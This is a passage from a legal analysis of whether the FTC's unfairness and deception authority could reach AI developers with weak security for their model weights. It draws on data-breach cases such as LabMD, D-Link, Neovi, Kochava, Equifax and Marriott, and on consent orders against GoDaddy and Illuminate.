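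The judges also wrote that substantial injury does not make a practice unfair unless the FTC's standard comes from a well-established policy in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. They based this on the 1980 letter, but their reading is hard to reconcile with the letter, which said that consumer injury could be sufficient by itself, or with the 1994 amendment, which treats public policy as optional evidence. This requirement made no difference in LabMD's case, because the judges found a suitable source in the common law of negligence, but a future defendant could use it to argue that the FTC must prove more than injury.

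### D-Link: flaws without a known victim

In January 2017, the FTC sued D-Link Systems, which sells internet routers and cameras. The agency alleged that the products' software had built-in login details that attackers could use to get in. It also alleged that D-Link had failed to keep secret a key it used to validate software updates, and had not used free software, available since at least 2008, to protect customers' login details on their phones. Maureen Ohlhausen, then a commissioner, voted against filing the complaint, according to WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer*.

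In September 2017, Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness charge in *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* He rejected D-Link's arguments that the FTC had no authority over data security and had to issue standards before it could sue, but he objected to the agency's account of the injury. The FTC described what attackers could do with the flaws but did not identify a single router or camera that anyone had hacked, even though the flaws had existed since 2011 and the agency said it had investigated thoroughly. The judge concluded that it had shown "a mere possibility of injury at best" and contrasted this with the thefts and fraud in *Wyndham*.

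Under the ruling, the FTC can still act before a theft in some cases. The statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury, and the judge allowed the agency to amend its complaint. The FTC might have succeeded with evidence that criminals were already searching for D-Link's routers, or had broken into other products with the same flaws. A list of weaknesses wasn't enough because it didn't show how likely an attack was.

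Judge Donato also suggested that the FTC could show injury from the purchase itself, since customers who pay for a secure device and receive an insecure one have arguably lost money even if no one hacks it. He thought this loss would be "in the ballpark" of a substantial injury if many customers suffered it. The FTC had not made that argument because it had deliberately kept the unfairness charge separate from D-Link's advertising. Three of its five deception charges survived, including one about D-Link's general claims of security. The Cause of Action Institute, which defended D-Link, reports in *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems* that the case later settled with no finding of liability.

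### What "reasonable" has meant in practice

The FTC's 2007 guide recommended security measures but didn't say that Section 5 required any particular one. Companies have had to infer the standard from the agency's complaints. The Atlantic Council study by Messieh looked for lessons in this record of 47 cases, and even the early complaints over stolen card data have a good deal in common:

| Alleged failing | BJ's (2005) | CardSystems (2006) | Wyndham (2012) |
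|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data | No encryption in storage or transit | Data kept in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Card numbers stored in readable text |
| Weak passwords | Default user name and password | No strong passwords to keep hackers from taking control | Factory passwords never changed |
| Open connections | Too few limits on wireless access | Too few limits between its computers and the internet | No firewalls at critical points |
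| Poor detection | Too little to spot or investigate intruders | Too little to spot or investigate intruders | No watch for malware from an earlier attack |

The FTC described many of the missing safeguards as "readily available". It said that some of the safeguards CardSystems lacked were simple and low-cost. Some of those D-Link lacked would have been free. The cost-benefit test is easy to apply when a safeguard costs almost nothing, because even a modest reduction in risk justifies the expense. The FTC did not have to argue in any of these cases that a company should have bought an expensive defence against a highly skilled attacker.

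The complaints are less helpful to a company that has fixed some of its problems. The FTC usually alleges that several failings, "taken together", made security unreasonable, and it doesn't say which would have been enough alone. So a retailer that encrypts card data but still uses a default password can see that it is at risk without being able to tell whether it has broken the law.

A company also can't safely treat the list as complete. Each complaint describes security that the FTC considered inadequate. A company could correct every failing in the table and still have defences that a determined professional could get through in a few weeks, and it couldn't tell from the complaints whether those defences would be reasonable.

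## Whether harm from stolen model weights fits the unfairness test

The hackers who broke into Wyndham's network took records about particular hotel guests, so the FTC could count the victims and add up the fraud. Model weights belong to the developer and normally contain no customer records. If a thief copies them, the developer loses valuable property, but the unfairness test protects consumers, not the company whose security failed. Someone may later use the stolen model to harm members of the public, but at the time of the theft nobody can say who will be harmed, or whether anyone will be.

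### From theft to injury

A thief with a stolen card number only has to spend money with it. Several more things have to happen before stolen weights hurt a consumer, and each of them might not:

| Step | Why it might not follow |
|---|---|
| A missing safeguard lets a thief copy the weights | A well-funded state operation might have got past the safeguard anyway |
| The thief gets the model running | The thief needs enough computing power and has to work out the model's architecture |
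| The thief, or someone who receives a copy, turns the model to harmful use | A government might keep the copy for its own research |
| The model makes an attack possible or more damaging | The attacker might have done as well with a model that anyone can download |
| The attack injures consumers | It might fail, or hit only military targets |

The second step is the least doubtful, since RAND found that running a stolen model costs very little compared with training one. The third and fourth depend on the thief's plans and on what other models can do at the time. Even if each of the four steps after the theft had a 50 percent chance of following the one before, only about 6 percent of thefts would injure consumers.

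The FTC would also have to prove afterwards that the harm was connected to the stolen model. An attacker has no reason to reveal which model they used, and a phishing email written with a stolen model may look just like one written with a freely available model.

### Injury to people who were never customers

Most of the people hurt by a stolen model would have had no dealings with the developer, but that alone would not defeat an unfairness case. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held a company liable for losses that fraudsters had inflicted on people who had never used its service.

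Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could create checks by typing in a bank account's details. For most of the site's six years, Neovi did not verify that the account belonged to the user, so fraudsters drew checks on other people's accounts. Neovi froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all the checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

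Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but the court said a company can injure consumers by contributing to someone else's scheme if the injury was "a predictable consequence" of what the company did, even if the company did not actually know of the harm. The court also rejected the argument that the victims would have had to protect their accounts anyway because criminals already had their bank details. An AI developer could likewise expect a court to reject the argument that the attackers would have found another model, provided the stolen one had helped them.

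The FTC had already won a case against Accusearch over harm to people who were not its customers. Accusearch's website, Abika.com, sold telephone records that outside researchers had obtained, almost inevitably through fraud or someone's breach of telecommunications law. According to the FTC's *District Court Bars Sale Consumers Telephone Records Third Parties* (2008), the trial judge found that stalkers and abusers had put some of the phone users at serious risk, and that changing phone companies involved costs. Accusearch did not dispute the injury on appeal, so the appeals court did not examine it.

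Qchex itself created and sent the checks, and Accusearch itself emailed the records to its customers. The Ninth Circuit stressed that Neovi was liable for its own deeds and took no position on whether aiding someone else's wrong would be enough. A developer whose weights are stolen has not supplied them to anyone. The FTC would therefore have to combine two cases that each involved only one of the elements it needs. It would use *Neovi* for the injury to strangers and *Wyndham* for the idea that a company can be responsible for what thieves do after getting past its weak security.

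Predictability was also easier to show against Neovi than it would be against an AI developer. Qchex had received hundreds of letters and thousands of phone calls about fraud, and its president testified that the company had expected fraudulent use from the start. No AI developer has had thousands of complaints about stolen weights. But a developer may have warned in its own safety framework that a thief could use the model to build weapons or attack computer networks, and the FTC could cite that warning as evidence that the developer had foreseen the harm.

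### How probable the harm must be

Once a stolen model has hurt people, the FTC can argue that the developer's weak security caused the injury. Before then, it has to show that the weak security was "likely to cause" injury, and judges and commissioners have disagreed about how probable injury must be to meet that standard.

The Commission took the broadest view in its 2016 LabMD decision. It considered the probability of an injury together with its size, and concluded that even a small chance of a very serious injury can make a practice unfair, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC LabMDs Data Security Practices Violated the FTC Act*. It did not require a precise calculation. Willkie's *FTC Finds Harm in LabMD Data Security Practices* (2016) notes that the risk must still be foreseeable. The Commission judges that risk at the time of the practice, according to AGG's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar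 for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases*. A developer therefore could not defend poor security by pointing out that nobody had yet misused its model.

For support, the Commission cited its earlier case against the tractor maker International Harvester. In that case, it had found a serious risk of death or injury even though the accident rate was below 0.001 percent, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Overrules LabMD Dismissal Finds Unfair Data Security Practices*.

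The narrower reading starts from the ordinary meaning of "likely". The administrative law judge in LabMD required a high probability of injury. When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the Commission's order in 2016, it doubted that the word could reasonably cover something with a low likelihood. It never settled the question, because it later threw out the order for vagueness. Meal (2024), in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, argues that "likely" means at least a 51 percent chance. He warns that under a looser test a court could treat a 1 percent chance, or even one in a million, as likely.

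The FTC's case against Kochava, a company that sold location data from mobile phones, produced a test somewhere between the two. The agency feared that buyers could trace people to places such as abortion clinics and then harass or attack them. In May 2023 Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the first complaint in *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava Inc*. His ruling listed more than a dozen phrases in the complaint such as "may be used" and "it is possible". He held that the FTC had to allege a "significant risk" that third parties would harm consumers, and that it had alleged only that they could.

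The FTC tried again with real examples of people harmed through the disclosure of similar data. Kochava objected that none of the examples involved its data. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc*, Winmill (2024) ruled that harm from similar sales supported the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm, and let the case proceed. He did not say what percentage makes a risk significant. The parties settled the case in a *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* filed in June 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2026), so the FTC never had to prove its allegations.

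Winmill took the phrase "significant risk" from *Neovi*, where, as Meal points out, the Ninth Circuit used it to explain when an injury is substantial, not when it is likely. "Likely" does usually mean "probable", but under Meal's reading the FTC could not stop the sale of a heater with a 40 percent chance of burning its owner until someone had been burned. The Kochava test avoids that awkward result, though it sets no numerical threshold for companies to plan around.

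### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers show how much depends on the choice between these readings. Suppose that a developer's weak security leaves a 2 percent chance each year that someone steals its weights, and that a theft has a 1 percent chance of leading to $100 billion in harm to consumers. The expected harm is:

0.02 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $20 million a year

The chance that the disaster happens in any one year is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 percent, which is one in 5,000.

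Under Meal's reading, the FTC loses because the chance of injury is far below 51 percent. Even over twenty years, it would be only about 0.4 percent. If the theft were certain, harm would still be improbable, because only 1 theft in 100 would lead to it. The FTC could therefore almost never act over weights before someone had misused them.

The Commission's LabMD reading would let the FTC continue to the rest of the unfairness test, because $100 billion is an enormous injury and 0.02 percent is at least twenty times the accident rate in the tractor case. But this comparison makes the FTC's case look stronger than it is. At one accident per 100,000 tractors, a company that sells a million of them can expect about ten accidents, so somebody will almost certainly get hurt. In the weights example, by far the most likely outcome is that nobody gets hurt. The tractor rate also came from actual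 accidents, whereas the 1 percent figure here is made up, and any serious estimate would rest heavily on guesses about what thieves would do.

The result under the Kochava test would depend more on evidence than on arithmetic. A complaint saying that a thief "could" use the model to attack a hospital would probably fail for the same reason as the FTC's first complaint against Kochava. The FTC would have a better chance if criminals had already used another developer's leaked model to injure people, since Judge Winmill accepted examples from other companies. The FTC would also need evidence that thieves were likely to reach this developer's weights.

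### Whether people could protect themselves

Of the three parts of the unfairness test, avoidability would be the easiest for the FTC to prove. Under *Neovi*, avoidability depends on whether consumers had "a free and informed choice". Someone who has never used a chatbot has no say in how a developer stores its weights. Customers can't avoid the harm by cancelling their subscriptions, because a thief could still use the stolen model against them. In the Kochava case, Judge Winmill accepted at an early stage that people could not avoid harm from a company they had never heard of.

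A developer might reply that people can limit the damage by updating their software or asking their bank to refund a fraudulent payment. Neovi made a similar argument, and the court answered that victims had to spend time and money to get refunds and had lost the use of their funds in the meantime. A refund also would not remedy an injury from a biological weapon.

### Security costs against consumer benefits

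The FTC would also have to show that the injury is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Only the benefits of the weak security count, not those of the model itself. A developer that spends less on guarding its weights may charge lower prices, and one that gives many researchers access to the weights may release better models sooner. Strict requirements could also hurt competition, because a start-up would find them harder to afford than Google would.

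The outcome depends on the safeguard. In the example above, a measure that cost $5 million a year and halved the chance of theft would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so leaving it out would fail the test. A $30 million measure would cost more than all the harm it could prevent. But if the chance that a theft leads to disaster were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the $5 million measure would prevent only $1 million in expected harm, and the developer could reasonably omit it. Nobody can currently measure that chance well enough to tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent.

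The FTC would therefore do best to choose a cheap, specific safeguard, such as removing access to the weights from staff who don't need it. Winmill let the Kochava case go ahead partly because the agency wanted only a narrow change, the removal of sensitive locations from the data. Meal objected that the FTC had called the cost "reasonable" without giving a figure, and the agency would need a figure at trial. The FTC had strong evidence on cost in *Neovi*, where an expert testified that large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely. Neovi answered with little more than one executive's unsupported statement, but a frontier developer could afford its own experts.

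### National security as supporting evidence

The worst result of a foreign government stealing model weights might be that the United States loses its lead in a military technology. That loss is a public policy consideration, so it could only be supporting evidence in an unfairness case. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) warns of a threat to US technological leadership from copying models' abilities through their outputs, which involves no weight theft. The same legal difficulty applies there, because a threat to national leadership is not in itself an injury to consumers.

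Government policy could still help the FTC's case slightly. An official warning that spies were targeting AI developers would make a theft more foreseeable and weaken a developer's claim that basic precautions weren't worth the money.

Courts also disagree about whether the FTC must find support for its case in some other law. The Eleventh Circuit said in LabMD that it must. In Kochava, Winmill refused to add that requirement because the statute doesn't contain it and the Ninth Circuit's cases don't apply it. A developer that sells nationwide could try to appeal an FTC order in the Eleventh Circuit, where both that requirement and the court's doubts about low-probability harm would help it.

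### A narrower case based on customers' own losses

The FTC would have a much easier case if the intruders also took customers' conversations or uploaded files, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. The victims would be identifiable people whose records the company held, as in the earlier data-breach cases, and the FTC would not need to predict what anyone might do with the model.

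Even then, the FTC might face a dispute about whether embarrassment and loss of privacy count as substantial injury. Winmill held that a sufficiently severe invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury by itself. Meal argues that Congress meant to cover only tangible harm, such as lost money or physical injury. The FTC could avoid much of that dispute if thieves had used the records for fraud or blackmail.

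Weights can also reveal some of the model's training text, and a thief with a private copy can query the model without limit. In his first Kochava ruling, Winmill gave less weight to information that buyers could only infer from the data or could get lawfully elsewhere. By that reasoning, the theft of a model trained on public web pages would be a weak privacy case. The case would be stronger for a model trained further on a hospital's patient notes, if the thief could extract those notes.

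Business customers might also lose money. A law firm could lose clients if its confidential documents leaked through a stolen custom model. Its loss would be far smaller than the $100 billion in the example but much easier to prove.

A case built on customer records would do less to protect the model. The developer could address the charge by moving those records to a better-guarded system, while leaving its main weights no safer. The FTC could seek better security for the weights only if the same weakness, such as a stolen administrator password, had exposed both the weights and the records.

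### Whether the problem belongs to other laws

A developer could argue that export control and national security law should deal with stolen weights. The officials who enforce those laws have access to intelligence about foreign spies, and they don't have to show that a military danger injures consumers. The developer might add that if the FTC could treat a tiny chance of an enormous disaster as unfair, it could also set security rules for chemical plants and virus laboratories.

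The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, addressed the part of this argument that concerns legal authority in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (Hartz, 2009). Accusearch had claimed that only the Federal Communications Commission could enforce the telecommunications law protecting phone records. The court replied that the FTC was enforcing its own statute and could act against an unfair practice even if the practice also broke a law that another agency administers, or broke no other law at all. There is also a practical reason for overlap, which is that neither export controls nor espionage law necessarily requires a developer to secure its weights. Export controls mainly restrict what a company chooses to send abroad, and espionage law punishes the spy.

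The point about chemical plants is harder to answer. The unfairness test keeps the FTC from becoming a general safety regulator mainly by requiring injury to consumers, and the Commission's reading of the test in *LabMD* weakens that limit when the feared disaster is large enough. If a foreign government steals a model and uses it only for military research, the loss may be grave, but it fits consumer protection law poorly. If criminals use the same model to empty people's bank accounts, the injury is much like the one in *Neovi*, and the FTC could act against the developer while prosecutors pursue the thieves.

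## Enforcement that waits for a breach, and intrusions nobody detects

The FTC can't bring a security case until it learns that a company's security is weak. It usually learns this from a breach, after the company, a bank or a journalist has noticed that someone took data. If a thief copies model weights and keeps quiet about it, there may be no sign of the theft for any of them to notice.

### How security cases start

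According to FTC official Mark Eichorn in *If the FTC comes to call* (Dissent, 2015), the FTC opens data-security investigations in response to news reports, complaints from consumers or other companies, and requests from Congress or other agencies, or on its own initiative. Many of those news reports result from notification laws. Every US state requires companies to tell people when someone steals certain personal information about them, such as their Social Security numbers, and when a company writes to a million customers, the press soon finds out.

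The 47 cases in the Atlantic Council study by Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin include both break-ins and flaws not known to have been exploited, but the study doesn't count the two separately. Legal scholars think most cases involve break-ins. *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, a law review article, says the FTC generally acts against companies that hackers have already compromised. In *Breached!*, the law professors Solove and Hartzog (2022) write that enforcers "wait until a data breach occurs" and that penalties then add only a little to what the company has already suffered.

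The FTC can act before a breach, as it did against Microsoft over Passport. In 2014 it also settled with Fandango and Credit Karma, whose mobile apps left customers' information vulnerable despite the companies' assurances of security. But outsiders can download an app and test it, while they can't test the servers that hold a developer's model weights unless the developer invites them or they break in.

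A breach doesn't always lead to a case. The FTC has said that it closes "more cases than we bring", according to SC Media, because it often finds that the company's security was reasonable on balance. It also said in *Commission Statement Marking the FTC's 50th Data Security Settlement* (Dissent, 2014) that a breach alone does not prove a violation.

In a 2017 post, the FTC explained why its staff had closed some investigations. Sometimes the stolen data was encrypted, or another agency was better placed to act. Staff were also more likely to drop a case if the danger was mostly theoretical, as with a phone flaw that a hacker could exploit only with "highly sophisticated tools" and the phone in hand. An AI developer's lawyer would certainly quote that line in a case about state attackers, who have such tools, but a stolen frontier model could do far more harm than a hacked phone.

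Waiting for a breach makes some sense for an agency with a few dozen staff in its privacy division. A breach helps staff decide where to look and provides the evidence of injury that the FTC lacked against D-Link. But a company can take large risks for years and face no consequences if it is lucky. Solove and Hartzog complain that the law sometimes imposes no penalty on organisations whose actions "created enormous unwarranted risks". The first of their *5 suggestions* for the FTC, in 2015, was more proactive enforcement.

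### Why a theft of weights may leave no trail

Stolen model weights don't produce the complaints that expose card theft. When thieves use stolen cards, banks see fraudulent charges on many of them and look for a shop where all the cardholders recently paid, and customers call to complain. Wyndham learned of two of its three break-ins through complaints like these.

Notification laws don't ensure that a stolen model is reported, because they cover specified kinds of personal information, which a weights file normally doesn't contain in any form the laws recognise. If thieves took a developer's most capable model but no customer records, the developer might not have to tell anyone under these laws. OpenAI gave much the same reason for not disclosing the 2023 breach of its messaging system. A duty to notify also depends on the company's honesty, and Uber concealed a breach while the FTC was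 investigating its security.

Securities and Exchange Commission rules also require publicly traded companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that would matter to investors. Anthropic would be subject to them once its shares were listed. But a company can disclose only the incidents it knows about, and it makes the first judgement about whether an incident is important enough to disclose.

Whether a theft is discovered also depends on the thief's motives. A criminal who wants a ransom has to tell the developer about the theft, but a government that wants to use the model gains more by keeping the theft secret, because a developer that doesn't know about it will leave the same route open for its next model. American intelligence agencies might find out, but they may not want to reveal how they know.

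### Equifax and Marriott

The FTC has handled at least two breaches that US officials attributed to Chinese state hackers. In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed China for an intrusion at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott had bought. In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of China's military with breaking into Equifax, a company that keeps credit records on most American adults. China denied involvement in both.

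Equifax received a warning in March 2017 about a serious flaw affecting a database that handled consumers' inquiries about their credit data. Its security team ordered staff to patch the vulnerable systems, but nobody checked that they had done so, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported from the FTC's allegations. In a post for businesses, the FTC (2019) listed further failings:

- An automated scan missed the flaw because Equifax had not set it up to check everywhere the software might be.
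- Equifax had not divided its network to limit how much an intruder could reach.
- It kept administrators' passwords in unprotected text files.
- It had left security certificates unrenewed for ten months.
- It failed to detect intrusions on its older systems.

An expired certificate can stop a monitoring tool from reading encrypted traffic, and intruders can then send data out unseen.

The Equifax breach affected about 147 million people. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and 50 states and territories. At least $300 million of that went into a fund for credit monitoring and victims' out-of-pocket costs. A $100 million civil penalty went to the Bureau, which can fine a company for a first violation.

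The intruders stayed much longer at Starwood. Two breaches began there in 2014, before Marriott bought the company in 2016. One went undetected for 14 months and the other until 2018, according to Treasury & Risk's *Marriott to Pay $52M, Upgrade Cybersecurity to Settle Probes* (2024). A third breach, of Marriott's own network, followed. The FTC said the three breaches affected more than 344 million customers worldwide, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Marriott and Starwood Over Multiple Data Breaches* (Dissent, 2024).

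The FTC charged that the companies had deceived customers by claiming to have reasonable and appropriate security. The alleged failings were again ordinary, including poor password controls, unpatched software and too little monitoring, according to Hunton's *FTC and Coalition of State Attorneys General Announce Settlements with Marriott*. The order became final on December 20, 2024 (Liebermann, Pastore and colleagues, 2025, *FTC's Consent Order Against Marriott*). The FTC had no power to fine Marriott for the breaches, Alston & Bird (2024) explained, but the company paid $52 million in a parallel settlement with 49 states and the District of Columbia.

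The attackers' identity seems to have made little difference to either case. Equifax settled seven months before the Justice Department charged anyone. Officials had been blaming China for nearly six years when the FTC acted against Marriott, but the agency's announcement called the intruders only "malicious actors". The FTC's charges concerned failures in patching, passwords and monitoring that would have left Marriott vulnerable to much weaker attackers too.

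An AI developer therefore shouldn't expect leniency just because the thief worked for a government. If the spies came in through an unpatched server, the FTC could treat the case much as it treated Equifax. Neither settlement shows how the agency would treat a company that had done the basics well but was breached through an exceptional effort. Both also involved the personal records of many millions of identifiable people.

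The FTC's order came ten years after the Starwood intrusions began. A late order can still protect future hotel guests, whose records will be just as sensitive as those the hackers took. It would do little about a stolen AI model, because by then the thieves would have done what they wanted with it and the model would be long obsolete.

### The key that Microsoft lost

The loss of a Microsoft signing key, a small secret file that let its holder forge credentials for other people's accounts, is a closer parallel to weight theft. In 2023 Chinese government hackers used the key to read email at several US agencies, including senior officials' email. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June, with the help of detailed activity logs it had paid extra for, and alerted Microsoft.

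Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote to the FTC, the Justice Department and the government's cybersecurity agency that July. His office's *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft* lists his four criticisms. One key could open the accounts of consumers, businesses and government agencies. Microsoft had apparently not kept the key in a hardware vault, though it advised customers to do so with theirs. Its software still accepted the key two years after it expired. Neither internal nor external audits had caught these problems.

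He asked the FTC to consider whether Microsoft had broken the order it signed over Passport, its earlier sign-in service. That order dated from December 2002. If it ran for the usual 20 years, it expired about six months before the State Department noticed the hackers, and the FTC would have had to rely on earlier lapses, such as Microsoft's acceptance of the expired key in 2021 and 2022.

Wyden also wanted a review by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that studied major incidents. In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published a likely explanation, that the key had leaked through a file saved after a system crash. It didn't correct the post until March 2024,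 when it said it had found no such file containing the key.

The board could not punish anyone, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. It is unclear whether the FTC acted on Wyden's request, because the agency doesn't disclose its investigations.

Wyden tried again on September 10, 2025, with a letter to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Wyden (2025) accused Microsoft of "gross cybersecurity negligence" that had led to ransomware attacks on hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025) reported that he partly blamed the default settings of Microsoft's software. His main example, according to his office's *Wyden Calls for FTC Investigation of Microsoft*, was a 2024 attack on the Ascension hospital system in which hackers obtained millions of patient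 records. The outcome of this request is also unclear. It would at least be easier to investigate, because the hospitals knew they had been attacked and could describe the harm.

Nobody noticed the theft of the signing key. The hackers were caught only because they had to use the key on Microsoft's live systems, where a customer spotted them in its logs. Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights can run the model in their own data centre without returning to the developer's systems, so no customer's logs would show its use.

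### What a year without a detected theft is worth

A developer might answer doubts about its defences by saying that it has never found a theft. How much that should reassure anyone depends on how good the developer is at detecting thefts.

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer's defences are inadequate. If they are, there is a 30 percent chance each year that someone steals the weights; otherwise, no thefts occur. The developer detects 20 percent of thefts.

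With inadequate defences, the chance of a detected theft in a given year is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 percent, so the chance of a quiet year is 94 percent. With adequate defences, every year is quiet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that the defences are inadequate after one quiet year:

(0.5 × 0.94) ÷ (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.485

The investigator should lower the estimate from 50 percent to about 48.5 percent, which is hardly worth doing. Better detection makes the quiet year more informative:

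| Share of thefts detected | Chance of inadequate defences after one quiet year | After five quiet years | Chance that someone stole the weights during one quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.5% | 42.3% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 42.2% | 17.2% | 1.7% |

At 20 percent detection, five years without a detected theft provide about as much evidence as one such year at 90 percent. The last column is more worrying because the developer with poor detection can truthfully report that it knows of no theft when there is still roughly a one-in-eight chance that someone took the weights that year.

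Even perfect detection would lower the estimate only to 41.2 percent after one year, because a developer with inadequate defences has a 70 percent chance of avoiding a theft in any one year. The five-year figures also assume that each year's outcome is independent of the others and that the developer never discovers a theft from an earlier year, although Starwood discovered one four years later.

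Enforcement that starts from breaches can penalise good monitoring. If two developers have equally inadequate defences and each has a 30 percent chance of a theft in a given year, one that detects 90 percent of thefts has a 27 percent chance of discovering one that year, while one that detects 20 percent has a 6 percent chance. An agency that waits for reports is therefore four and a half times as likely to hear about the developer with better monitoring. The FTC partly offsets this by giving companies credit for reporting a breach and cooperating with law enforcement, but a company that never looks for intruders has no breach to report and so doesn't need the credit.

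### Acting before anyone finds a theft

An employee who knows that an AI developer's access logs are full of gaps can tell the FTC, whether or not anyone has stolen the model weights. Twitter's former head of security made this kind of disclosure about the company in 2022. Whistleblower evidence is particularly useful in a deception case because internal documents may be enough to show that a claim was misleading.

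But insiders can be wrong or see only part of the system. The FTC's 2017 post gave the example of a purported insider who said that a company didn't dispose of old data securely, when the company had credible evidence that it did. Insiders also have little financial incentive to report to the FTC. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in a large case. The FTC has no comparable programme, and there is usually no fine to share in a first case over a security promise.

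The FTC could also send a developer a civil investigative demand before any breach, asking who can copy the weights, how long the company keeps its logs and whether staff noticed the last simulated theft. The company would have to answer under oath. But a demand must describe the conduct under investigation, so the agency needs some idea of what might be wrong before it sends one. The demands that Anthropic and OpenAI received in October 2026 followed incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves. The FTC also can't obtain records that nobody kept. If the developer deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators can establish that it did, but they can't find out what the deleted logs recorded.

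Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file special reports without suspecting them of a violation. In 2016 the agency used this power to order eight makers of mobile devices, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to explain how they decided which phones would get security updates, and it published its findings in February 2018. It used the same power on AI developers in January 2024, when it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of the largest technology companies to describe their investments and partnerships, although that study was about competition.

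An FTC study of weight security could ask every frontier developer the same questions. If four kept access logs for two years and a fifth for two weeks, the FTC would know to look more closely at the fifth. The most useful question would be how many simulated thefts each company's staff had caught, because a developer's statement that it knows of no theft doesn't show how well it detects theft. Federal paperwork rules generally require White House approval before an agency sends identical questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers for the FTC to stay below that limit.

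Such studies are slow. The one on phones took 21 months, and a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. The FTC can't publish trade secrets, and it would have good reason to withhold other details that could help an attacker, so customers might learn little from the final report. To make a developer fix anything, the FTC would have to open a separate case using what it had learned from the study.

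Mandatory incident reporting would take away a company's choice of whether to disclose. A 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, which proposed detailed rules in 2024. It isn't clear that an AI developer would count as an operator of critical infrastructure. To encourage candour, the law also generally prevents regulators from basing an enforcement action on information obtained solely through such a report. Some states have begun to require large AI developers to report certain safety incidents.

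Developers can't report thefts they don't detect. If they detect 20 percent of thefts and report all of them, the government still doesn't hear about the other 80 percent. A reporting duty could even discourage a company from looking harder, since each intrusion it finds brings paperwork and perhaps a lawsuit. Also requiring developers to report the results of simulated thefts would reduce that temptation, because a company with poor monitoring would have to report the simulated thefts it missed.

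## What consent orders require, and whether outside assessments improved security

Most of the FTC's data-security consent orders require an outside professional to examine the company's defences at regular intervals, so the agency can learn about weak security before a thief exploits it. That would be valuable for model weights, since their theft may go unnoticed. But it only helps if the examiners find the weaknesses a thief would use.

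### The clauses of a current order

Two recent orders show what the FTC now requires. One, which became final in May 2025, is against GoDaddy, which hosts websites, many of them for small businesses. The FTC alleged that GoDaddy had marketed its hosting as secure since at least 2015 but had failed to use standard security tools since 2018, and that intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites between 2019 and December 2022.

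Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to keep student records. According to the FTC, a hacker got into its databases and took personal data on 10.1 million students, including health information, almost two years after a vendor had warned the company about flaws in its network. The FTC's order against Illuminate became final on June 5, 2026. Neither company admitted the allegations, and both orders require outside assessments.

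| Clause | GoDaddy | Illuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on misrepresentation | How well it protects its hosting and customers' information, what security technology it uses, and which security schemes it complies with | How well it protects personal information, and how quickly it will tell schools and students about a breach |
| Security programme | Within 90 days | Within 90 days |
| Network tests | Daily scans for known flaws, yearly simulated attacks | Scans every four months, yearly simulated attacks |
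| Outside assessment | Yes, after the first year and then every two years | Yes, after the programme's first 180 days or more and then every two years |
| Yearly certification | A senior executive of each GoDaddy company in the order | The chief information security officer |
| Incident report to the FTC | Within 10 days of notifying another government body | Within 14 days of notifying another government body |
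| Duration | 20 years | 10 years |

The ban on misrepresentation largely repeats what Section 5 already prohibits, but a company that breaks an order can owe civil penalties. GoDaddy's order also bans false claims about complying with a security programme sponsored by a government or standard-setting body. A similar clause in an AI developer's order might cover a false claim to comply with the White House accord.

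The security programme is a set of written procedures. GoDaddy must put one employee in charge of it, assess security risks every year, choose safeguards to match them, test those safeguards and report to its board. The order also names particular safeguards, most of which correspond to an alleged failing. The FTC said GoDaddy didn't keep track of its computers and software, so the company must now keep an inventory that raises an alert when a program is out of date. The FTC also said GoDaddy didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity besides a password. GoDaddy must now require a form of it that resists phishing, and codes sent by text message don't qualify.

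Illuminate has to delete student data it doesn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026), the FTC strengthened these requirements after public comments, and many of the recommendations in those comments came from the center. An AI developer could similarly delete surplus copies of its weights, but it has to keep the copies it runs.

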